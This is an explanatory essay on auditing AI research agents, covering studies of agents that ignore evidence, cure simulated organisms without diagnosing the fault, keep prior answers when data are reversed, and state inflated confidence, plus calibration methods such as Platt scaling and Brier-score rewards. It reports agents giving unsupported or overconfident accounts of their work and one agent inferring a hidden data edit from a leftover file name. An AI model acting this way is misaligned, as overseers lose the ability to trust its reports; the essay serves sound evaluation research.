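An agent can overclaim by stating a conclusion it lacks the evidence for, or one that the evidence it collected contradicts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in agents working across eight scientific domains, on tasks from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in solution. The study covers more than 25,000 runs, but its analysis of reasoning uses a sample of traces. A language model labeled each step in these traces as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or updating a belief, then linked the steps that depended on one another.

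In 68% of the sampled traces, the agent gathered a result but never used it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

These figures are shares of traces, so a long run that ignored one result counts as much as one that ignored twenty. The 74% of traces without a revision may include runs where the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise, so agents didn't necessarily ignore refutations in all of them. Ignoring evidence also isn't always harmful, since a result that confirms a routine step may need no response. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks such as setting up a simulation (82% of traces), where they also succeeded most often, and least often in tasks that required testing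 hypotheses (60%).

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, was also the annotator. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other (92.6%). That agreement is good, but the sample is small. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, since the other two were GPT-4o, from 2024, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in *Into the Unknown*, so these percentages may not apply to current agents.

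Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including the actual tool calls and results. One or two steps raised success rates on routine tasks, such as building a machine-learning model. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, success rates rose only when agents received nearly the whole run. Showing an agent how to begin may therefore do little for work where unsupported conclusions matter most.

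### Fixing a fault without finding it

Labels on a trace can show that an agent passed over a result, but in real research nobody knows for certain which result should have determined the conclusion. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated organisms. Each has 20 genes in a hidden network, three external signals and three measurable traits. The researchers introduce one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. It must then name the fault and, after that, propose a treatment.

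All seven models treated organisms successfully more often than they diagnosed them correctly. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored every one to health but scored only 55% on diagnosis, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and scored 35%. The diagnosis scores are imprecise (the 95% interval for Opus is about 31% to 79%), but on a larger set of 60 organisms, Opus successfully treated 98% and diagnosed 53%. The gap arises because a treatment can act on a gene further along the network and compensate for the fault without correcting it. An agent that concluded a gene was the cause because restoring it cured the organism would therefore often be wrong.

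The researchers could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they could check whether the agents were able to get the evidence they needed. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. Running too few experiments didn't explain the agents' failures either. Sessions in which a model ran more experiments than its own median had a diagnosis rate of 26%, compared with 29% for the rest.

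Gogleva and colleagues call an experiment discriminating if the true fault and a plausible rival would produce different results. Agents chose these experiments 24.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 19.2% expected from random choice. They ran so many experiments that 91% of sessions on the relevant organisms included at least one discriminating result before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. In one session, the agent tested the gene G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008. After 14 more experiments, the agent still blamed G008, although it went on to cure the organism.

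The 91% somewhat overstates how much information the agents had. A discriminating result rules out one rival, and organisms with rivals had 2.3 on average. The researchers also used their knowledge of the hidden network, which the agents lacked, to decide which results were discriminating.

### Working out what each explanation predicts

To find where the reasoning failed, the same team cut off records of real sessions just before the diagnosis and gave them to all seven models with varying amounts of help.

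| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate causes, and the result each cause predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two candidate causes, and the result each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full record and two candidate causes | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could pick the decisive result out of a median of 22 experiments and interpret it correctly when told what each candidate cause predicted. Without those predictions, accuracy fell sharply for every model. The weakest model did no better than guessing, which would have scored about 50% because the models had two candidate causes to choose from and answered "undetermined" only once in 301 answers.

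Interpreting a result as evidence for one explanation requires knowing what results the other explanations would have led to, and the models couldn't work this out reliably. This may be partly due to the task, because predicting the effect of a fault requires understanding how the network works, and 22 experiments may not be enough for anyone to learn that.

The models were also poor at recognising when a result could not distinguish between two causes. When the causes predicted values closer together than the measurement noise, only 30% to 53% of answers identified the result as uninformative. The models usually chose the cause whose prediction was closer to the result. An agent that does this will find support for some explanation in almost any data, so the contrary-result question is especially important when the reported effect is small.

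Based on these findings, an auditor can check each explanation in a report by listing its main rivals, writing down what each would have predicted for the experiments the agent ran, and comparing those predictions with the results. A language model can probably be trusted with the comparison, but the predictions should come from a person or a simulation, because the models failed at making them.

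Agents also did better when they had pushed the true cause both up and down, making the right diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Gogleva and colleagues point out that agents may test a gene more thoroughly once they suspect it, so this result alone doesn't justify a rule that agents should test both directions. One of their baselines, a scripted program that systematically blocked and boosted every gene and knew the general form of the equations, scored only 10% on diagnosis, which supports their caution.

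### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Supplying a contrary result is the most direct way to learn whether it would have changed a claim. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) does this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. One question asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The supplied data support the right answer, PECAM1, because it is the most active of the four options in endothelial cells relative to all other cells.

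For each question, the researchers made three altered copies of the data. For the neutral copy, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which should not change the answer. For the withdrawn copy, they removed the evidence, in this case by deleting PECAM1. For the reversed copy, they made the data support a different option, in this case by swapping the values of PECAM1 with those of PAX7, a muscle gene. They chose the deciding statistic in advance and recomputed it on every copy to confirm that each edit had worked. They then ran the same agents on every version.

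They count an answer as grounded in the evidence if it meets all of the following conditions:

- The agent gives the right answer on the original data.
- On the withdrawn copy, it changes its answer or states that the data don't support one.
- On the reversed copy, it switches to the option that the data now support.

On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs gave the right answer with the original data, so accuracy was 100%. Five runs changed their answer to match the reversed data, and three of those also responded when the data was withdrawn, so grounded accuracy was 3 in 16, or 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the withdrawn copy but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

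Across all 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy and 41% grounded accuracy. They answered 83% correctly with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Answers on the neutral copies matched the originals 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the same data did, so random variation doesn't explain the changes in their answers.

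Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. PECAM1 is a textbook marker of endothelial cells, and a biologist who found PAX7 in its place would first suspect a labelling error. The question is also about what the original researchers used, which a later change to the data file can't alter. But a biologist would mention that suspicion, and in most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Zhang and Li also found that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%).

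Prior knowledge seems to be the main reason the agents didn't always follow the evidence. On ten of the questions, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data, but often didn't base their answer on the analysis when they already had one in mind. Hiding names is a simple precaution wherever an agent might recognise the expected result, although it also keeps the agent from using background knowledge that could help with a harder problem.

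The multiple-choice format accounts for some of the failures on withdrawn data. In 35% of runs on withdrawn data, agents stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those cases they still gave the original answer because they had to choose one. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit agents received for the original answer on withdrawn data, with no loss of accuracy on the original data. The option didn't help with reversed data, which do support an answer.

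Language models that grade traces can miss conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. Zhang and Li gave a judge model the agent's trace and the original answer key, as a benchmark would. The judge scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that ignored it only 12% of the time. When they instructed the judge that matching the key wasn't enough and that the evidence had to support the answer, it did so 83% of the time. An auditor who uses a judge model should therefore ask it whether the evidence supports the answer, and not base the grade only on agreement with an expected answer.

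A simpler check, which required each agent to state whether the data supported its answer, also did fairly well. Among runs that followed the reversed evidence, 84% claimed full support, compared with 13% of those that kept the original answer. Agents that kept the original answer often reported the lack of full support when required to, but the answer itself gave no sign of it.

Anyone applying this test to a new study has to keep clues to the edit out of the altered files. During development, one agent found an old file name inside a compressed file and worked out from it that two genes had been swapped. The auditor also needs repeated runs on unaltered data to see how often the answer changes without an edit. On four harder synthetic genetics problems, two runs of Claude Sonnet 5 on the same data agreed only 25% of the time, so a changed answer there would be weak evidence that the edit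 caused it. The main obstacle is that each altered copy requires a full run. For a project that takes days, an auditor could keep the earlier work fixed and rerun only the final analysis and write-up on altered results. That would test whether the conclusion follows from the results, but not whether the agent chose the right experiments.

### Whether a trace shows the real reasoning

Critics of trace audits can object that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer. Zhang and Li cite earlier work to this effect and add a logical argument. For any trace and answer, one can imagine two agents that produce the same text on the original data but respond differently when the data change. A single run therefore can't show whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence.

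The objection applies most to the figures from Ríos-García and colleagues, which depend on links between written steps. An agent could take a result into account without writing about it, which would make the 68% figure too high, or carefully discuss evidence that played no part in its answer, which would make the figure too low. The objection has little force against findings about whether agents did the work they reported. If the logs contain no record of a reported experiment, it doesn't matter what the agent was thinking. The objection also doesn't affect the diagnosis results, because Gogleva and colleagues scored the experiments that agents ran and the answers they gave.

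Traces are still useful for finding problems. If the agent never tests its explanation in the trace, the auditor has good reason to doubt it, whatever went on inside the model. A tidy trace is a much weaker reason to trust an explanation, so the auditor should reserve the altered-data test for important claims that have passed every other check.

### Whether a bad route matters if the answer is right

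A reader who needs only the answer may reasonably not care how the agent reached it. The cured organisms were in fact cured, and an agent may be more reliable when it recalls a well-established fact than when it derives that fact from a small dataset.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Its agents measure how a material conducts and stores heat by running experiments and fitting a simulator to the results, and they report each property with a 95% range. In some tasks, the simulator omits some real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample. In those tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time overall, and 82% of the time when its conclusions didn't name the missing physics. Astra had chosen experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the simulator's flaw made little difference.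 An auditor who rejected every measurement without a correct explanation would have thrown away many good ones.

A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct measurement either. At its default settings, Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of runs, and in those runs its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time.

The same experiments also show that an agent's correct prediction doesn't confirm its estimates of a material's properties. Agents had to predict the result of a further measurement they weren't allowed to make. When the simulator lacked real physics, the result fell within Opus 5.5's predicted range every time, but its ranges for the material's properties contained the true values only 62% of the time.

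How much an agent's reasoning matters depends on what the reader will do with its conclusion. A cure that works in one organism is enough for a reader who only has to treat that organism, but treating a different organism or designing a drug against the cause relies on the diagnosis, and a successful cure is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. The reasoning also helps predict whether the agent will succeed again. Ríos-García and colleagues found that, on tasks that required testing hypotheses, an agent had a less than 10% chance of succeeding four times in a row, so a single correct answer was a poor guide to the next.

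## Getting a confidence score from one run and recalibrating it

Auditing a conclusion can take an expert hours, so someone with a hundred claims from an agent needs a quick way to score them and decide which to audit first. A single run can produce such a score. The raw score is usually too high, but a simple formula can correct it if the evaluator has enough earlier claims already known to be right or wrong.

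### Where a score can come from

The easiest score to get is the probability the agent states when asked. The evaluator needs only the agent's text and can ask about any claim. However, the agent produces the number the same way it produces the rest of its text, so "95%" may be little more than a habitual phrase.

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. If the provider exposes these token probabilities, an evaluator can get a confidence score by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability it assigns to "true".

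Averaged token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, given what the model has already written, not how likely the claim is to be true. An agent has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong. Scores can also be taken from the reasoning itself, but *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what these scores detect is length, since shorter chains of reasoning are more often correct.

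A trajectory score is based on the whole run, including how token probabilities change from step to step and how many steps the agent takes. It requires token probabilities for every step and earlier runs with known outcomes, which are used to learn which features predict failure. It still misses errors that don't affect those features. For example, an agent may produce similar token probabilities and take a similar number of steps whether its dataset is mislabelled or correctly labelled.

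### Why raw scores are too high

Models tend to be better calibrated early in training than at the end. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that appeared. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours calibration. If the model's high probabilities were too high overall, scaling them all down by one factor would reduce the penalty, and training should find such a simple improvement. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward.

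Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, changes the token probabilities. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same models before and after this tuning. Most of the tuned versions put nearly all their probability on one option, so their scores barely separate likely answers from certain ones. The effect of training models to reason before answering varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral models still concentrated their probability on a single option, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models spread it over several and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect this is due to differences in the providers' training, which they couldn't inspect.

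Grading also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, and the model scores better by abstaining.

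Right-or-wrong grading rewards a correct answer regardless of the confidence stated with it, so it doesn't penalise false confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. An equally accurate model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these figures.

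### A benchmark of scientific questions

Müller and colleagues also tested scores for long answers. They generated 685,000 responses with up to 20 open-weight models, sampling 250 questions from each of seven science and mathematics datasets and ten responses per prompt. On the multiple-choice datasets, the model judged each option separately, so it couldn't simply favour option A.

The instruction-tuned models mostly gave one of a few high confidence scores, which had no meaningful relationship with whether the answer was right. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on the harder datasets. Asking a model whether its answer was true and using the token probability as the score was no better, because several models assigned nearly 100% to "true" almost every time.

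Another method scores each token by whether its likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the scores together. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each of 300 tokens scores 99%, the whole answer scores about 5%. Only agreement among repeated answers tracked accuracy well, and measuring it requires more than one run.

ECE can be misleading. In one pair of results from the benchmark, the scores unrelated to correctness had the lower ECE. This can happen when a model gives nearly everything a high score and is usually right.

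These results are weak evidence about the best current agents, because the models had only 7 to 70 billion parameters and every question had an answer key. Stated confidence can work much better in other settings, as it did at the final step of the web searches that Li and colleagues tested.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Reasoning for longer can make a model more overconfident. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took statements from reports by the UN's climate science panel and asked a model to guess whether the report had labelled each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. With no reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses were 6% too high on average. With up to 384 tokens of reasoning, they were 21% too high. On a similar test about cancer hazards, the excess rose from 16% to 36%.

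The extra confidence didn't come with extra accuracy. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a short reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum budget. Web search raised it to 88%, although the search may have found the original sentence with its label attached. The test measured how strong the model thought the scientific evidence was, which is different from its confidence in its own answers.

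*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way that a model's confidence in a hypothesis could rise without the hypothesis becoming more likely to be true. The model adopts the hypothesis at the start and then writes text consistent with it. If its confidence depends on how much of the text agrees with the hypothesis, it becomes more confident as it writes. The argument assumes that the model never changes its mind, so it fits a short answer better than a web search in which the agent switches approach eight times.

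In other studies, reasoning improved calibration in some cases and worsened it in others. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before and after solving a problem. Confidence was often better calibrated afterward, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated in models that interpret images. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with several valid solutions.

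So the effect depends on the model, the task and the type of score. An evaluator should collect calibration cases using the reasoning budget the agent will have when deployed, because a correction fitted to short reasoning may be wrong for long reasoning.

### Platt scaling

Recalibration replaces a raw score with an estimate of how often claims with that score turn out to be true. Platt scaling does this with a curve that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

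recalibrated probability = sigmoid(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of the raw score p. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a stated 90% becomes about 52%. Its log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20. Halving this gives 1.10, subtracting 1 leaves 0.10, and the sigmoid of 0.10 is about 52%. The same values turn 99% into 79% and 60% into 31%. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores toward 50%, and a negative b lowers all scores.

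To find a and b, the evaluator collects claims with known outcomes, records the raw score for each, and uses standard logistic regression to choose the values that make those outcomes most probable. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to cap it first, for instance at 99%. The evaluator should then measure calibration on claims not used in the fitting, since the curve will look better than it is on the claims used to fit it.

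Platt scaling can't improve discrimination. Converting raw scores to log-odds, multiplying by a positive a, adding b, and applying the sigmoid all preserve the order of the claims. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. If the raw scores contain no information, the fitted a will be close to 0 and every claim will get roughly the base rate.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 after right-or-wrong training, so recalibration could only turn it into a base rate. The average token probability of the same model's answers was nearly as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. But its AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any score they tested on those questions, so recalibrating it would have been worthwhile.

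### Learning from the whole trajectory

Improving the ranking requires more information about each run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computes 48 features from the token probabilities of an agent's run. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. The calibrator multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and applies a sigmoid. This is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one, and it can change the order of the runs because different features can rank them differently. A reduced version drops the less useful features.

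They tested it on eight benchmarks. They used a judge model to classify each run as a success or failure, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. The table shows results for SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Score | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
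| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Trajectory features, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. On SimpleQA and GPQA, it reduced ECE and left AUROC almost unchanged, as expected. The small changes in AUROC probably arise because cross-validation fits a separate temperature to each part of the data. On HLE, where the agent usually fails, ECE stayed high. With b at 0, temperature scaling leaves a score of 50% unchanged and can't move a higher score below 50%. Platt scaling can, but it wasn't among the baselines, so the table overstates how much of the improvement on HLE required 48 features. The gain in AUROC on GPQA, from 0.61 to 0.71, is better evidence that the trajectory adds information.

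Trained on only 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, the calibrator had lower error than neural networks trained on the same data, and its results varied much less. The most useful single feature usually came from the start or end of a run.

Zhang and colleagues then tested calibrators on benchmarks they hadn't been trained on. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. It did worse on GPQA, where its ECE was 0.304 and its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.102 and 0.71 for a calibrator trained on GPQA.

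A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, ranked HLE runs as well as one trained directly on HLE (AUROC 0.645 versus 0.644), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (ECE 0.504 versus 0.031). Refitting a and b on some HLE results could therefore have corrected most of the error without retraining the calibrator.

They also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. It had a better ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse AUROC (0.65 against 0.69) and Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). Stating 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, so the general calibrator's probabilities were of little use for deciding which runs to trust.

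### Rewarding accurate confidence

Anyone who can train the model can change the reward that made it overconfident. Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. It then equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, whatever confidence the model states. With the Brier term, the same guess earns an average of 0.04 if the model states 20% and −0.60 if it states 100%.

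The expected reward can also be written as q(2p − q), which is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true probability. A model that overstates its confidence by that much would earn more by giving no answer and stating 0%, which earns 0. A guess with honestly stated confidence still earns slightly more than no answer, so the reward discourages overstating confidence without discouraging guessing.

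The reward needs both parts. With the Brier term alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has a similar problem even when added to the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

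Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
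| Same, with a separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and unlike recalibration, it also improved discrimination. On new datasets, the trained model's ECE was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. When the team trained on mathematics instead, a separate confidence model was better than the Brier-trained model at ranking correct mathematics answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), so training the agent itself isn't always better.

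Prompting helped much less. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, a smaller effect than Kaddour and colleagues got from the bug-finding prompt.

Later work trains more than one confidence score. *CALIBER* (2026) asks the model for its confidence before and after reasoning. It trains the first score to predict whether the model can solve the question, and the second to predict whether its answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

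### Scoring each step against the final outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the Brier reward to tasks with many steps. The agent, also built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, made six attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step it gave a probability that the attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it according to how close that probability was to the outcome. An extra term kept its confidence from going to 0% or 100%. The experiment compared four variants of the reward with a control that rewarded the agent only for giving its confidence in the right format.

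Across all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the variant, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of this improvement came from matching the scores to the agent's low success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so forecasting 5.7% for every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054.

The ranking of early steps improved too. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent succeeded about as often as before, on roughly 20% of attempts.

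After training, the agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at the same task would fail. Within a task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, and no variant met the experiment's preset criterion for improvement. For a research agent, this kind of score could help decide which projects to attempt, but it would be less useful for choosing between two attempts at the same analysis.

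After the same training in TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the agent got better at telling its successful attempts from its failed ones, but only in the first few steps. Because the agent was trained again in TextWorld, this result shows that the method can work in a second environment, but not that confidence learned in one environment transfers to another. Results from a third environment, a simulated online shop, were inconclusive because the agent succeeded too rarely.

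### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the evaluator can see inside the model and how many claims or runs have known outcomes. The cut-offs in the table are rules of thumb rather than experimental results.

| Access to the model | Known outcomes | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Fewer than 50 | Rank claims by stated confidence, and report the base rate as the probability |
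| Text only | 50 or more | Platt scaling of stated confidence |
| Token probabilities for the answer | 50 or more | Platt scaling of stated confidence or token probabilities, whichever has the higher AUROC |
| Token probabilities for every step | 100 or more | A calibrator with a few trajectory features |
| Ability to train the model | Hundreds to thousands of tasks with automatic checks | A reward with a Brier term, then Platt scaling |

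Even 50 outcomes give only a rough correction, since the standard error of the success rate alone can reach 7 percentage points. With fewer outcomes, a fitted curve may mostly reflect chance.

When an agent moves to a new domain, the evaluator should expect its probabilities to become miscalibrated before the score stops ranking claims correctly, as happened when the MMLU-Pro calibrator was applied to HLE. The easiest fix is to keep the existing score, check a random sample of claims from the new domain, and refit a and b. The sample should also show whether the score still ranks claims correctly, but this takes more claims than refitting does. With 25 true and 25 false claims, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

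If the agent chooses its own questions, the evaluator has to keep sampling its claims, including some with low confidence scores, and refit the correction as the outcomes come in.

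## Combining repeated runs and different models

A score from one run can't show whether the agent would have reached a different conclusion on another try. An evaluator can run the agent again or give the same question to a different model. If the conclusions conflict, the reader has a reason to be less confident. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the runs may all be right or may all have made the same mistake.

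### What disagreement can reveal

An ensemble is a set of runs or models whose answers the evaluator combines, using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. What the evaluator can detect this way depends on what differs between the runs or models.

| What the evaluator repeats | What can differ | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, with one model | Random choices while writing the answer | The model has no settled answer |
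| The whole research run, with one model | Searches, data cleaning, choice of test | The conclusion depends on choices made along the way |
| The whole research run, with different models | All of these, plus each model's training | The conclusion depends on which model did the work |

Repeating only the final answer takes little compute, but it misses most of what can go wrong in research. Suppose a coding error made an agent drop half the patients from a trial. If the evaluator asks it ten times to state a conclusion from the resulting table, it will probably give the same wrong conclusion each time. It has a chance of avoiding the error only if it redoes the analysis from the start.

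### Repeated answers from one model

The simplest method is self-consistency. The evaluator asks the same question several times, takes the most common answer, and uses its share of the answers as the confidence score. If seven of ten answers match, the score is 70%. Agreement among repeated answers was the only score that tracked accuracy well in Müller and colleagues' benchmark. It still needs recalibrating, like any other raw score.

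Counting matches works for short answers, but ten full-sentence conclusions may all have different wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, solves this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

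semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose seven of ten answers mean that a drug reduces pain, two mean that it has no effect, and one means that it makes pain worse. The semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten meant that the drug reduces pain, it would be 0. An evaluator who counted every wording as a separate answer would get ln 10 = 2.30 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

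Neither self-consistency nor semantic entropy can detect a wrong answer that a model gives every time. Self-consistency is then 100% and semantic entropy is 0, the same as when the model gives the right answer every time.

### Comparing answers across models

Before large language models, researchers handled this problem with deep ensembles. They trained the same network several times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions, which roughly approximates a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights. Training a large language model several times costs too much, so evaluators use existing models from different companies instead.

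In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use this approach to catch confident errors. (MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* lists the work under ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.) The method has three steps:

1. Measure how much the model's answers differ in meaning from one another.
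2. Measure how much they differ from the answers of other models of similar size.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

A large gap means the model's answers are similar across repeated runs but differ from other models' answers. For example, a model whose answers differ from one another by 0.05 on average, and from other models' answers by 0.60, has a gap of 0.55.

Hamidieh and colleagues call the first figure aleatoric uncertainty and the gap between the two figures epistemic uncertainty. Their overall score adds these together, so it equals the second figure, the average disagreement with other models. The labels are imprecise, because a model's answers can also vary when it lacks a fact that a search would supply.

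The cross-model score was tested on ten tasks with five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of answers. The cross-model score had a higher average AUROC on every task, with the largest gain (0.15) on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, the gap between models was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, so it flagged confident errors. On SimpleQA, the cross-model score raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is not much better than chance.

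Comparing answers across runs or models works best when a question has one right answer. On a news summarisation task, models can write many different but valid summaries, so disagreement is weak evidence of error. Open-ended research has the same problem, because two agents can report different true findings from one dataset. An evaluator can partly avoid this by asking other agents whether one agent's claim holds.

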